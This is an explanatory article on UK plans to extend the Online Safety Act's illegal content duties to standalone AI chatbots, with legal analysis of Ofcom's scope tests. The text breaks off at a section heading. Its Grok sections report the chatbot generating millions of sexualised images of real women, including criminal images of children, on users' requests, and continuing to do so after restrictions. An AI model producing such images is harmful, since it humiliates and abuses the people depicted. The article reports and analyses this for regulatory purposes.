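# The UK's plan to extend the Online Safety Act's illegal content duties to all AI chatbots

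## The Online Safety Act and the February 2026 announcement

The Online Safety Act 2023 is a UK law that requires certain internet services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and of harm to children. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. The Act covers only some AI chatbots, depending on how they work. In February 2026, after people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of women and children, the British government said it would make every chatbot provider meet the Act's duties on illegal content. In April 2026, Parliament gave ministers the power to do this, but they have not used it yet. The Act therefore places no new duties on standalone chatbots, which answer from their own model, do not search the live internet and do not let users share content with one another.

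### What the Act regulates

The Act imposes duties on companies over how they design and run their services, rather than over individual posts. The UK government's *Online Safety Act: explainer* (2025) describes these as duties to have "systems and processes" for reducing the risk that people use the service for crime and for removing illegal material when it appears. Ofcom judges whether those systems are good enough. Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for the House of Commons Library, notes that Ofcom cannot resolve individual users' complaints but can use them as evidence of how well a service protects people. The Act also created some criminal offences, such as encouraging serious self-harm, which apply to the person who sends the message and are separate from the duties on companies.

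Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services* lists three kinds of service in scope: user-to-user services, search services, and services on which the provider itself publishes pornography. Section 3 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines the first two. A user-to-user service, such as a social media site, forum or dating app, is one on which a user may encounter content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared. A service qualifies if it has a function for sharing such content, even if nobody uses it, and whatever proportion of the service's content comes from users. A search service is or includes a search engine that can search more than one website or database.

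The Act can apply to foreign companies. A user-to-user or search service has the necessary link with the UK if it has a significant number of UK users or treats them as a target market. It also has this link if people in the UK can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

These definitions apply whether or not a service uses AI. A chatbot can count as a search service if it searches the live web, and as a user-to-user service if its users can share its output with each other, but a standalone chatbot is neither.

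"Illegal content" in the Act means content that amounts to a criminal offence. Offensive or false material qualifies only if it meets the definition of an offence, though the Act has separate duties to protect children from certain legal material. The strictest duties apply to priority offences, against which companies must take proactive measures. The *Explanatory Notes* (2023) to the Act place terrorism offences in one schedule, child sexual exploitation and abuse offences in another, and the remaining priority offences in a third, including those covering fraud, intimate image abuse, assisting suicide and the sale of illegal drugs or weapons. The government's explainer says companies must remove other illegal content where there is an individual victim, where users flag it, or where the company learns of it in some other way.

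The illegal content duties require providers to assess the risk of illegal content on their services and take proportionate steps to reduce it. What counts as proportionate depends on the risk of harm and on the provider's size and capacity, so a small forum does not have to do everything a large social network does. Providers had to finish their first risk assessments by 16 March 2025, and Ofcom could enforce the duties from the following day. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

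Ofcom's codes of practice set out measures that a provider can take to meet its duties. On 16 November 2026, Ian Murray, the minister for online safety, laid one new code and changes to four others before Parliament (Murray, 2026, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*). Among other things, Ofcom now recommends wider use of hash matching, in which a service compares content with a database of known illegal material. Measures like this suit services that carry files from one person to another. They are much less effective for a service that produces new images or text on request, because a database of known material will not contain that output. This is part of the reason ministers have not declared that the existing rules apply to all chatbots. In March 2026, the UK government argued in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), a paper justifying the new power to Parliament,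 that chatbots work differently enough from search engines and social media to need "more tailored duties".

### What the government promised in February 2026

The UK government made the announcement in a press release, *PM: "No platform gets a free pass"* (2026), published on Sunday 15 February. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, was to speak to parents and young people the next day. Three of the release's many proposals needed changes to the law.

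The government promised to quickly close what it called a "legal loophole" and make every chatbot provider comply with the Act's illegal content duties. In the release's notes to editors, however, it said only that it was tabling an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill, a large criminal justice bill then going through the House of Lords, to "allow the government to require" chatbots outside the Act to protect their users from illegal content. The bill would therefore give ministers the power to impose duties later, rather than impose them itself.

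The government also wanted a power to act quickly on a consultation about children's wellbeing online, which it planned to launch in March. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill would provide this power, and the House of Commons would vote on any measures made under it. The government said these might include a minimum age for social media and limits on infinite scrolling, which it could introduce "within months" without waiting for a new Act each time. The consultation would also consider restricting children's use of AI chatbots, which is a separate issue from the illegal content chatbots may produce.

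The remaining promise concerned the data of children who have died. Ellen Roome, whose 14-year-old son Jools died in April 2022, had campaigned for a change after social media companies refused to give her access to his accounts. A preservation procedure already existed. Ofcom's *Statement: Data Preservation Notices* explains that, from 30 September 2025, Ofcom had to order relevant services to keep a child's data once a coroner had supplied certain information about the death. The government now proposed that the data be preserved in every case unless the child's online activity was clearly irrelevant. This change was also to go into the Crime and Policing Bill.

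### When the law changed, and how far

The announcement had no legal force, and on 16 February the government had not yet put the text of either Crime and Policing Bill amendment before Parliament. Some readers nonetheless took it for a change in the law. The Office of the Duke and Duchess of Sussex's *One Mother's Fight Just Changed the Law* (2026) declared of Roome's campaign that "today, that persistence became law", but went on to report that the government would table amendments. Press coverage was often more careful. *UK targets all AI chatbots after Grok uproar* (2026), from the German public broadcaster DW, described a planned change and included Ofcom's observation that the existing law did not reach every chatbot. The government's own release quoted Andy Burrows, chief executive of the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, calling the package a "downpayment".

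The amendments followed two weeks later. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) set out both on 2 March. The ministers explained that work with Ofcom had shown the Act to have "an uneven application" to generative AI, and that they were leaving the detailed design to regulations, which are laws ministers make under a power in an Act. The government's memorandum of the same day explained more fully that ministers could not write the duties into the bill because, until they had consulted, they lacked evidence about which measures would work.

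That is a reasonable argument for a power, but the power also left the timing and substance to ministers. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who had proposed her own chatbot amendments, objected in the Lords on 18 March that the "very broad power is not matched by substance" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

The bill received Royal Assent, the King's formal approval, on 29 April 2026. Section 248 of the resulting *Crime and Policing Act 2026* took effect that day and added section 216A to the Online Safety Act. Under section 216A, the Secretary of State "may by regulations amend" the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content. Chatbot companies' duties did not change when this power took effect.

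The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, which received Royal Assent on the same day, does not extend the Online Safety Act to AI chatbots. The power that could do so is in the other Act. Privacy Laws & Business' *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act adopted* wrongly reported that the schools Act "brings AI chatbots within the scope of the Online Safety Act".

The two Acts differ in how firmly they bind the government. Under the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026*, the Secretary of State "must" use the new power over children's access to internet services after the children's consultation, and there are deadlines for the first regulations, though the minister decides what provision is appropriate. For illegal content from chatbots, the minister "may" make regulations under section 216A but doesn't have to. The section's only deadline requires ministers to report their progress to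 Parliament by 31 December 2026, unless they lay draft regulations first.

Under the Crime and Policing Act, a coroner in England or Wales who learns that a child aged 5 to 17 has died will have five working days to tell Ofcom, unless the coroner has no duty to investigate or the child's data is irrelevant. This duty did not start at Royal Assent either. By July 2026 ministers had brought into force only a supporting provision on how regulations may refer to documents that change over time.

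The main dates for chatbots are these:

- **15–16 February 2026:** the government announces that it will extend the illegal content duties to all chatbot providers.
- **2 March 2026:** ministers table the amendment containing the power.
- **29 April 2026:** the Crime and Policing Act receives Royal Assent, and section 216A comes into force.
- **8 December 2026:** the government opens a consultation on how to use the power.
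- **31 December 2026:** ministers' progress report to Parliament is due.
- **26 January 2027:** the consultation closes.
- **Later in 2027:** the government has promised to lay regulations, which both Houses must approve.

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport gave the closing date and promised regulations in *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), but it gave no month for the regulations. Parliament passed the original Act in October 2023, and Ofcom could not enforce the illegal content duties until almost seventeen months later, so the new duties may also take time to follow. Regulations that adapt an existing regime might take less time to put into practice, but Ofcom may again have to write guidance and codes.

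### The change of ministers

A new government is now responsible for keeping the February promise. Starmer announced on 22 June 2026 that he would resign, and stayed on as caretaker while the Labour Party chose a successor (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Starmer announces he'll resign as UK prime minister*, 2026). He left office on 20 July. *Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister* (Frayer, 2026) reports that Starmer went to Buckingham Palace to resign, and that Burnham followed shortly afterwards to accept the King's invitation to form a government.

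In February, Liz Kendall was responsible for online safety as technology secretary, heading the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Burnham's government later divided up that department's work. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), dated 22 July, online safety went to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, while AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office. Chatbot regulation under the Online Safety Act is therefore handled by a different department from the rest of AI policy. Lisa Nandy was the enlarged department's Secretary of State by 8 September, when she made the statement recorded in *Online Safety* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. Murray is the minister under her who handles online safety. Section 216A did not need amending after the reorganisation, because "the Secretary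 of State" in a British statute means whichever Secretary of State has the responsibility at the time.

The new ministers have kept the commitment, and their wording is if anything firmer than their predecessors'. In the March memorandum, the government spoke of making regulations after consultation "if the evidence supports this course of action". By December, according to Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026), the government was asking for views on how to close the gap, not whether to close it.

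## Grok's sexualised images and the dispute with X

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X. People can use Grok privately through its app and website. Since December 2024, they have also been able to mention Grok's account in a reply on X and get a public answer in the same thread. In late December 2025, many users began replying to photographs of women and children, asking Grok to undress them, and Grok's account posted the resulting images. X restricted the feature twice in January 2026, after threats from British ministers and action by several other governments, and Starmer later said that Britain had won.

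### How the images spread

Making and spreading a fake sexual image of a real person used to take several steps. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes how a person had to find a capable tool, obtain a photograph of the target, generate the image in private and then post it somewhere else. On X, a single short request was enough because the photograph was often already there and Grok's answer was a public post.

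Plain requests worked, so users did not need to trick the software either, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a briefing from AI Forensics, a European non-profit that studies technology platforms. In the group's data, 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies to someone else's post.

xAI had allowed adult content on Grok's website since August 2025, when it introduced a "Spicy Mode" there. On X, requests to put women in bikinis increased during December. The Independent reported that X gave users a feature for altering real photographs on 29 December. Two days later Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had generated, and demand surged. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an investigation for The New York Times, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and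 8 January. In the previous nine days it had posted 311,762.

### Counting the images

AI Forensics published the first large count of Grok's sexualised images on 5 January, in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). It had collected about 20,000 images generated by Grok without selecting for any type of content.

The New York Times ran two AI models over a much larger set, one to find images containing women and the other to classify them as sexual or not. Reporters then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit that campaigns against online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the result.

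| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million out of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, from 29 December to early January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or about 3 million out of 4.6 million |

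The two estimates in the millions differ partly because The New York Times counted only women and chose a conservative figure. The Center also counted men and children, and its definition of a sexualised image included images of anyone in underwear or swimwear.

Neither figure is an estimate of how many images were illegal. A picture of an adult in a bikini may be lawful, and some users may have asked Grok to alter pictures of themselves. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the Center did not assess consent. The counts also cover X worldwide, so they do not show how many victims were British. The totals are still very large. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material about real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

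The numbers for children are less certain. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center's sample contained 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children, which the Center scaled up to an estimate of 23,338. With so few cases, sampling error gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes about age. AI Forensics reported that 2% of its images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, based on age estimates by Google's Gemini model. These people were not necessarily in minimal clothing.

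The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that identifies child sexual abuse images online, provided better evidence that Grok had produced criminal material. It found that Grok had created criminal sexualised images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Black Country Radio's *'Get a grip' on Grok, Starmer tells X*. Kendall (2026), in *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*, told MPs that the images included topless images of girls. The Foundation's finding does not show how common such images were, but it does not depend on a statistical estimate.

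### Ministers, Ofcom and X in January 2026

Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until that Friday to explain how it was protecting people in the UK (Ofcom, 2026). On the Thursday, Starmer told a radio station that the images were "disgraceful" and that he had asked for "all options to be on the table" (CBS News, 2026).

On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. A Downing Street spokesman said this was "not a solution" and insulted victims, and that it proved X could "move swiftly when it wants to do so" (LBC's *Starmer slams insulting changes to Elon Musk's Grok chatbot*). The limit greatly reduced the number of images, but paying subscribers could still make them. AI Forensics found that verified users' share of the images rose from 22% to virtually all.

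In DSIT's *Technology Secretary statement on xAI's Grok image generation and editing tool* (2026), Kendall promised Ofcom the government's "full support" if it used its powers. She also said the government would use the Crime and Policing Bill to ban nudification apps, which undress people in photographs.

On Monday 12 January, Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X. It would examine whether X had:

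- assessed the risk of people in the UK seeing illegal content, and updated that assessment before making significant changes to the service
- taken appropriate steps to stop people seeing non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material
- removed illegal content quickly once it knew about it
- assessed the risks to children and used effective age checks to keep them from seeing pornography.

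The duty to update the risk assessment is especially relevant here because X had introduced a new way to edit photographs two weeks earlier.

Kendall announced the same day that she would speed up a law against creating non-consensual intimate images with AI. Hours later Starmer threatened to bring Grok under control if X did not, and Downing Street suggested the government might stop using X (Roch Valley Radio's *Starmer threatens to control Grok*).

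On Wednesday 14 January, Starmer told the House of Commons he had heard that morning that X was acting to comply fully with UK law. He welcomed this, if it was true, according to V2 Radio's *UK 'won't back down' in row with Elon Musk's X* (2026). Late that day xAI announced new restrictions. X said it would no longer let anyone, including subscribers, prompt Grok's account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". It also blocked the feature in places where such images are illegal, according to Particle.news.

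Ofcom called this a "welcome development" on 15 January but kept its investigation open. On the same day, a justice minister signed the regulations to bring the creation offence into force, Davies-Jones (2026) told a Commons committee in *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images*. On 6 February it became a crime to create a deepfake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask for one. The law already prohibited sharing such images, and possessing intimate images of children, real or artificial.

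Parliament had created the new offence in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A Liberal Democrat peer complained that ministers had "had the power for months" to bring it into force, and asked why they had waited for a crisis (Westminster Brief's *Social Media*). The criticism is fair, because ministers needed only to sign regulations, which they did three days after promising to act quickly.

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation on 3 February. The investigation covers xAI as well as X, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026). The office is examining whether the companies processed people's personal data lawfully in developing and running Grok, and whether they had safeguards against harmful manipulated images.

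### Musk's objections

Over the weekend of 10 and 11 January, Musk said that the UK government "wants any excuse for censorship". Ofcom addressed this type of complaint when it launched its investigation two days later. It said that it does not tell platforms which posts to take down, and that the Act does not require X to restrict what people in other countries see. The investigation concerned how X managed a risk, and much of the material at issue was already illegal to share.

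The objection is stronger against blocking X altogether. In the most serious cases Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, which would also cut British users off from everything lawful on it. Ofcom acknowledged in February that such an order could affect freedom of expression and that the law sets a high bar for granting one. It has not sought one against X.

Musk had also said on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. xAI's terms make users responsible for what Grok produces. Users who request illegal images are clearly at fault, but xAI's software made these images, whereas a social network does not normally make the pictures its users upload. AI Forensics argues that the company could foresee the misuse because it required no workaround.

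### Starmer's claim of victory

On 16 February, when he announced the plan to extend the Online Safety Act, Starmer said that the government had threatened action and that "we won that battle in relation to Grok" (Daily Sabah). Eaton agreed, writing in the New Statesman that "it was Musk who blinked first" (Eaton (2026), *Starmer's war with Big Tech*). Starmer used the example again at London Tech Week in June, saying "So we took them on" (Starmer (2026), *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026*).

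There is good evidence that the flood of images on X subsided. AI Forensics found that people in minimal clothing appeared in about half of Grok's images around the new year and in fewer than 10% by 13–14 January. Much of the fall therefore came before xAI announced its wider restrictions late on the 14th. X may have started applying them before the announcement, or limiting access to paying subscribers may have changed what people asked for. The New York Times reported that by 22 January Grok's account was largely ignoring requests to put women in bikinis.

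Grok was still putting people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the restrictions did not apply to its app or website. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of it showed people who appeared to be minors, which the group reported to the French authorities. On 20 January, people could still use Grok to make sexualised images of individuals.

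This was a large exception, because the offence that took effect on 6 February covers creating an image even if nobody shares it, and the private version of Grok could still produce more explicit images than the public one. X did reduce public posting, which had made the January images so damaging by humiliating people in front of their followers and letting others copy the idea.

For the most detailed test of X's restrictions, Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology collected just over 2 million public conversations with Grok on X between 19 February and 27 March 2026. X had refused their request for data, so they used ten accounts to fetch the most recent conversations at random times each day. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these conversations, and the researchers could still retrieve the images from 50,041 of them.

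They used an AI model to flag conversations in which a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied. One researcher checked all 2,643 flagged conversations and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the full sample. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Without them, the share is 2.94%.

Confirmed cases appeared throughout the five weeks, and on one day they exceeded 6% of the conversations with images. About four in five of the people targeted appeared to be women. Nine accounts made a fifth of the requests, so X could have prevented a noticeable share of them by suspending very few users.

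The types of request also suggest that X may have blocked requests for bikinis while missing others with much the same purpose. Only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved replacing someone's clothes with swimwear, but 54.1% involved a sexualised outfit of some kind, such as a bunny suit, and 42.2% involved removing clothing or exposing more skin. Fontana and colleagues point out that a request to change an outfit or a pose can look harmless to a filter that doesn't also consider the photograph and the rest of the conversation.

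The study has no data from before the restrictions, so it cannot measure how much they helped. Its 3% is not comparable with the 41% and 65% from January, because those figures include any sexualised image, whereas Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests involving real people. Annotators used their own judgement of what was intimate instead of the definition in UK law. The 3% figure also covers users worldwide, and X may have restricted British users more tightly than others.

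Starmer's claim is therefore partly right. X stopped the mass public undressing seen in January, but Grok continued to sexualise real people on X for at least two more months, and X's January measures did not cover Grok's app and website.

### How much Britain contributed

Britain was one of several countries putting pressure on X at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. According to AI Forensics' timeline, French authorities began investigating on 2 January, three days before Ofcom contacted X. On 8 January, around the time X limited the feature to subscribers, the European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok. Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok by 12 January, a step Britain never took. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, the day xAI announced the wider restrictions.

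Accounts from the time mostly attribute the changes to this combined pressure. Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026) said they followed "concerns among global regulators". The law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* pointed to the investigations by Ofcom, California and other regulators.

British pressure probably contributed to both X's subscriber limit and xAI's wider restrictions. X introduced the limit just as Ofcom's deadline was expiring, and Starmer knew that X was acting before xAI announced the restrictions, so somebody had evidently told the British government what was coming. Ofcom could also threaten a heavy fine. But there is no good evidence that X would have refused to act without this pressure.

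### Ofcom's investigation since February

Ofcom's unfinished investigation is the British action that could lead to a legal finding against X under the Online Safety Act. In February, Ofcom said that it had sent X legally binding requests for information and that such cases typically take months. It could not investigate xAI over illegal images made with the standalone Grok app, because the Act did not cover those images. It was considering a narrower case about whether xAI used adequate age checks for pornography.

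Ofcom narrowed its investigation into X to the company's duties on illegal content and, for the time being, dropped its examination of X's duties to protect children from harmful material. It announced the update on 14 October in *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026) and gave the details on the official case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

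Ofcom said this was because it had found that, under certain conditions, account holders who had not proved they were adults could still see pornography that X was supposed to restrict. X fixed the fault as soon as Ofcom raised it. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had started the investigation. Ofcom made no finding on whether X had broken its duties to children, and said it might return to the question if new information emerged.

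The investigation still covers child sexual abuse material, because that material is illegal content. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X breached its duties, it will issue a provisional notice, and X can respond before Ofcom makes a final decision. In October, Ofcom said it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year. By early December, almost eleven months after opening the case, it had not issued a provisional notice, so it had neither fined X over the Grok images nor found that X broke the law.

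The October announcement also covered X's handling of illegal hate speech and terrorist content, which is separate from the question of whether X broke its duties over Grok. X had made commitments to Ofcom about this content in May, as The Next Web's *Musk's X commits to UK regulator on hate speech* reported, and had now delivered its first quarterly report on them. X's response had improved somewhat, but Ofcom remained concerned (The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026)).

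### From Grok to "all AI bots"

After claiming victory over Grok, Starmer said "we've got to do it with all AI bots". He argued that Britain had been able to act against X only because of how X works. Kendall had said in January that the Online Safety Act "has given us the tools to hold X to account" (City AM's *Liz Kendall welcomes X's Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues*). Those powers applied because X is a social network, where users could see the images in each other's threads. They did not cover images that people made privately in the Grok app, and would not cover other standalone chatbots.

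The incident therefore supports extending the Act to private image generation, where the January restrictions had the least effect. It provides little evidence for including text-only chatbots in "all AI bots", because almost everything researchers counted was an image. An extension also would not have given X new duties over the images that Grok's account posted publicly, because the Act already applied to them. Those images raise a question of enforcement, which Ofcom has yet to resolve in its investigation.

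On 3 December 2025, before the images began appearing in large numbers, Kendall told a Commons committee that the government would look at how chatbots should be regulated.

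## Why standalone chatbots fell outside the Act

Parliament passed the Online Safety Act almost a year after ChatGPT's release, but the Act has no category for chatbots. A chatbot has duties under it only if it works in some way like a social network, a search engine or a pornography site, and even then the duties may not cover everything it produces. Ofcom at first focused on explaining which chatbots the Act covered, and only later set out which it did not. Ministers call the exclusion of standalone chatbots a loophole, while one academic lawyer argues that it follows from how Parliament designed the Act.

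### What brings a chatbot into the Act

A chatbot is a user-to-user service if its users can share content with one another through it. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) gives the examples of a group chat in which several people talk to the same chatbot, and a library in which users publish chatbots they have made. Saving an image from a chatbot and posting it on another site does not count, because nobody else encounters the image through the chatbot. If the other site is a user-to-user service, it has the same duties over the image as over one made by hand.

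The illegal content duties on a user-to-user service mainly concern user-generated content, so the company is not responsible for everything on the service. Section 55 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines this as content that a user generates, uploads or shares and that another user may encounter on the service, including content that the user makes with software or an automated tool.

Under section 55, a company's own chatbot does not count as a second user when a person exchanges private messages with it. A bot is a user only if it can interact with user-generated content and the provider does not control it, either directly or through someone else. What ChatGPT writes in a private conversation on OpenAI's own app therefore reaches only one user, the person who asked.

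If a chatbot is a search service, its duties concern search content. Section 57 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines this as what people may encounter in search results or by clicking on them, with exceptions for advertisements and news publishers. An answer the model produces without searching is not search content. According to Ofcom, a service that falls into more than one category has the duties of each.

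By contrast, the Act's pornography rules clearly cover output that only one person sees. Under section 79 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, they apply to pornography that an automated tool generates in response to a user's prompt, "no matter for how short a time" it is visible. Content is pornographic if it is reasonable to assume that its maker's sole or main purpose was sexual arousal. Text alone does not count, however explicit.

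These rules mainly require providers to use age checks that are "highly effective" at keeping children from seeing the material. Asking users to state their age is not enough. Providers must also keep a written record of their methods and publish a summary. The age-check duty took effect in January 2025. It does not require providers to stop adults from generating illegal pornography.

Some services are exempt from the user-to-user and search duties even though people can share content or search on them. The official notes to the *Online Safety Act 2023* list internal business tools, services that schools provide for education, and services on which users can only comment on or rate what the provider publishes. A chatbot that a company offers only to its own staff would normally be exempt as an internal business tool.

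### The same output on five services

A chatbot might produce both a pornographic image of a real adult who has not consented and a message encouraging someone to end their life. It can be difficult to decide whether a machine's output amounts to an offence, but if both are illegal content, the provider's duties depend on the kind of service on which the chatbot produced them.

| Service | Duties over the image | Duties over the message |
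|---|---|---|
| Grok's public account on X | Illegal content duties | Illegal content duties |
| A Grok app without search or sharing | Age checks only | None |
| A chatbot that searches the web | Illegal content duties if it found the image by searching; age checks if it generated the image | Illegal content duties if the message came from a search; otherwise none |
| A site where users publish chatbot characters | Illegal content duties, according to Ofcom, though this is disputed for private chats | The same |
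| A companion bot that produces pornography, without search or sharing | Age checks only | None |

On X, Grok replies in public threads, where other users can see the image or message. These replies are less obviously user-generated content, because Grok's own account posts them. One argument is that a person who asks Grok to undress someone is using it as an automated tool, so the result is that person's content. If Grok operated independently of X's provider, it could count as a user itself. On either view, X has illegal content duties over the material.

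*Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), by the law firm Winston Taylor, casts doubt on this. It argues that whatever a provider's own account posts is not user-generated content, whether a person or a chatbot runs the account. The objection is strongest when a company's bot posts without being asked. It is weaker for Grok's images, since users requested them and often supplied the photograph. Ofcom is investigating X on the basis that the duties apply, but has not yet made a decision that would test the objection.

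If the Grok app had no search or sharing functions, no other user could encounter the image through it. xAI would have to check users' ages because the app can generate pornography, but it would not breach the Act if an adult who passed the check requested the illegal image. The adult might still commit a separate crime by creating the image. xAI would have no duty under the Act over the message, because it is neither pornography nor visible to anyone else.

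Whether the Act's search duties cover a chatbot that searches the web can change from one answer to the next. If someone asks about depression and the chatbot retrieves a forum post encouraging suicide, the post is probably search content, but the same words are not if the model writes them without searching. An image that the model generates is also outside the search duties, even if the chatbot searched the web for an earlier question in the same conversation.

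Even the answers that do come from a search may not count as search results under the Act. Rei-Anderson (2026), in *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, a post for the CREATe research centre at the University of Glasgow, points out that search results must respond to "a search request made by the user". A chatbot may run a search the user didn't ask for, using search terms it generated itself. However, the Act defines searching as searching "by any means", so a court could well treat the user's original question as the request.

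Winston Taylor identifies a further problem with applying the *Online Safety Act 2023* to chatbots that rely on another company's search engine. Under section 229, a service does not "include" a search engine controlled by someone who controls no other part of the service. A company could therefore argue that its chatbot merely uses someone else's search service. But the Act defines a search engine's operations as including generating responses to search requests, and the chatbot company does control how its model writes the answer.

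Sites where users publish their own characters, such as Character.AI, are user-to-user services because people can encounter characters that others have made. Ofcom went further in its open letter and said that any text, images or videos these characters create are user-generated content. Rei-Anderson doubts this because no other user can encounter what a character writes in a private chat.

The answer may depend on who made the character. Suppose Anna publishes a character and Ben chats with it privately. Anna has arguably generated the character's messages using an automated tool, and Ben is another user who encounters them. This supports Ofcom's reading, although the site could argue that its own model generated the words and Anna only wrote the character's description. If Anna chats with her own character, no other user is involved and Rei-Anderson's objection seems right.

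Companion bots that do not let users share characters are usually outside the illegal content duties. Winston Taylor contrasts Replika, where people talk to their own AI companion, with Girlfriend GPT, where they can share characters with others. A companion bot that generates pornographic images must still check users' ages. In January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into the age checks of Novi, which runs an AI companion service, according to GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety*. Mondaq's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* identifies the service as Joi.com.

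A companion service that added a public forum would become a user-to-user service, but the illegal content duties would still not cover pornography that the bot generates privately. Section 8 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* excludes the provider's own pornographic content from those duties and leaves it to the pornography rules. The provider would have to deal with illegal images that users posted on the forum, but would need only age checks for the ones they generated in private.

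### How Ofcom explained the Act

Ofcom published its open letter on 8 November 2024, after the death of an American teenager who had formed a relationship with a chatbot. Users of a chatbot platform had also created "virtual clones" of dead children, including Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. The letter explained that a chatbot could fall under the Act if it let users share content, offered search or provided pornography, and urged companies to prepare for their duties. It did not explain that a chatbot with none of these features would have no duties under the Act, so the Act seemed to cover more chatbots than it did.

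In April 2025, Andy Burrows of the charity Molly Rose Foundation complained that Ofcom had repeatedly declined to state whether chatbots could trigger the illegal content duties (The Star, *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns*). He said that if the Act had loopholes, Ofcom should "stop dodging the question" and explain how to close them.

That month, Mark Bunting, Ofcom's director for online safety strategy delivery, told MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the Act treats illegal content from AI like any other illegal content, but that the legal position of some services was "not entirely clear". He said the Act covered chatbots and character services in some circumstances, but probably did not cover simply chatting with a chatbot. Ofcom later published a similar position, though Bunting presented his as a probable reading of the Act.

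In November 2025, Bunting described Ofcom's approach to chatbots as "case by case". *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law* (Figueiredo, 2025) reported that Ofcom had admitted services such as ChatGPT were in a grey area. A case-by-case approach is hard to avoid when the law depends on individual features, and ChatGPT had gained a web search function since the Act was passed. But the approach gave the public little idea of which services had duties.

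On 10 December, Kanishka Narayan, then the minister for AI and online safety, asked MPs to point out gaps in the Act's coverage of chatbots. Bunting had already described the main gap to MPs more than seven months earlier. *UK minister asks lawmakers to point out Online Safety Act's gaps* (Hersey, 2025) reports that Narayan also defended the existing approach of regulating AI sector by sector.

Ofcom described the gap in plain terms on 18 December. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot is not subject to regulation if it:

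- only lets people interact with the chatbot itself, and not with other users
- does not search multiple websites or databases when it responds
- cannot generate pornographic content.

A chatbot falls outside the Act only if it meets all of these conditions. One that meets the first two but can generate pornographic images must use age checks, though it has no illegal content duties.

The test kept Ofcom from investigating xAI over illegal images made with the standalone Grok app. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that images a chatbot makes without searching the internet are generally outside the Act unless they are pornographic or users can share them with other users of the chatbot. The Act therefore may not cover everything that a regulated chatbot produces.

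Ofcom's statement concerned only the creation of illegal images "in this case". It left open the question of xAI's age checks, so it did not put xAI entirely beyond Ofcom's reach. CMS read the statement more broadly, as meaning that Grok had no user-to-user or search element and fell outside Ofcom's jurisdiction.

Burrows's complaint was fair in that Ofcom took more than a year after its open letter to publish a clear account of what the Act left out. But the basic tests of sharing, searching and pornography did not change in that time, and a better explanation could not have closed the gap. The 2024 letter counts everything a user-made character produces as regulated content, but the February 2026 statement excludes private conversations with a chatbot that involve no searching or sharing. These positions are inconsistent, and Ofcom did not explain which one applies to a private chat with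 a character that someone else has published.

### A loophole or a limit of the Act's design

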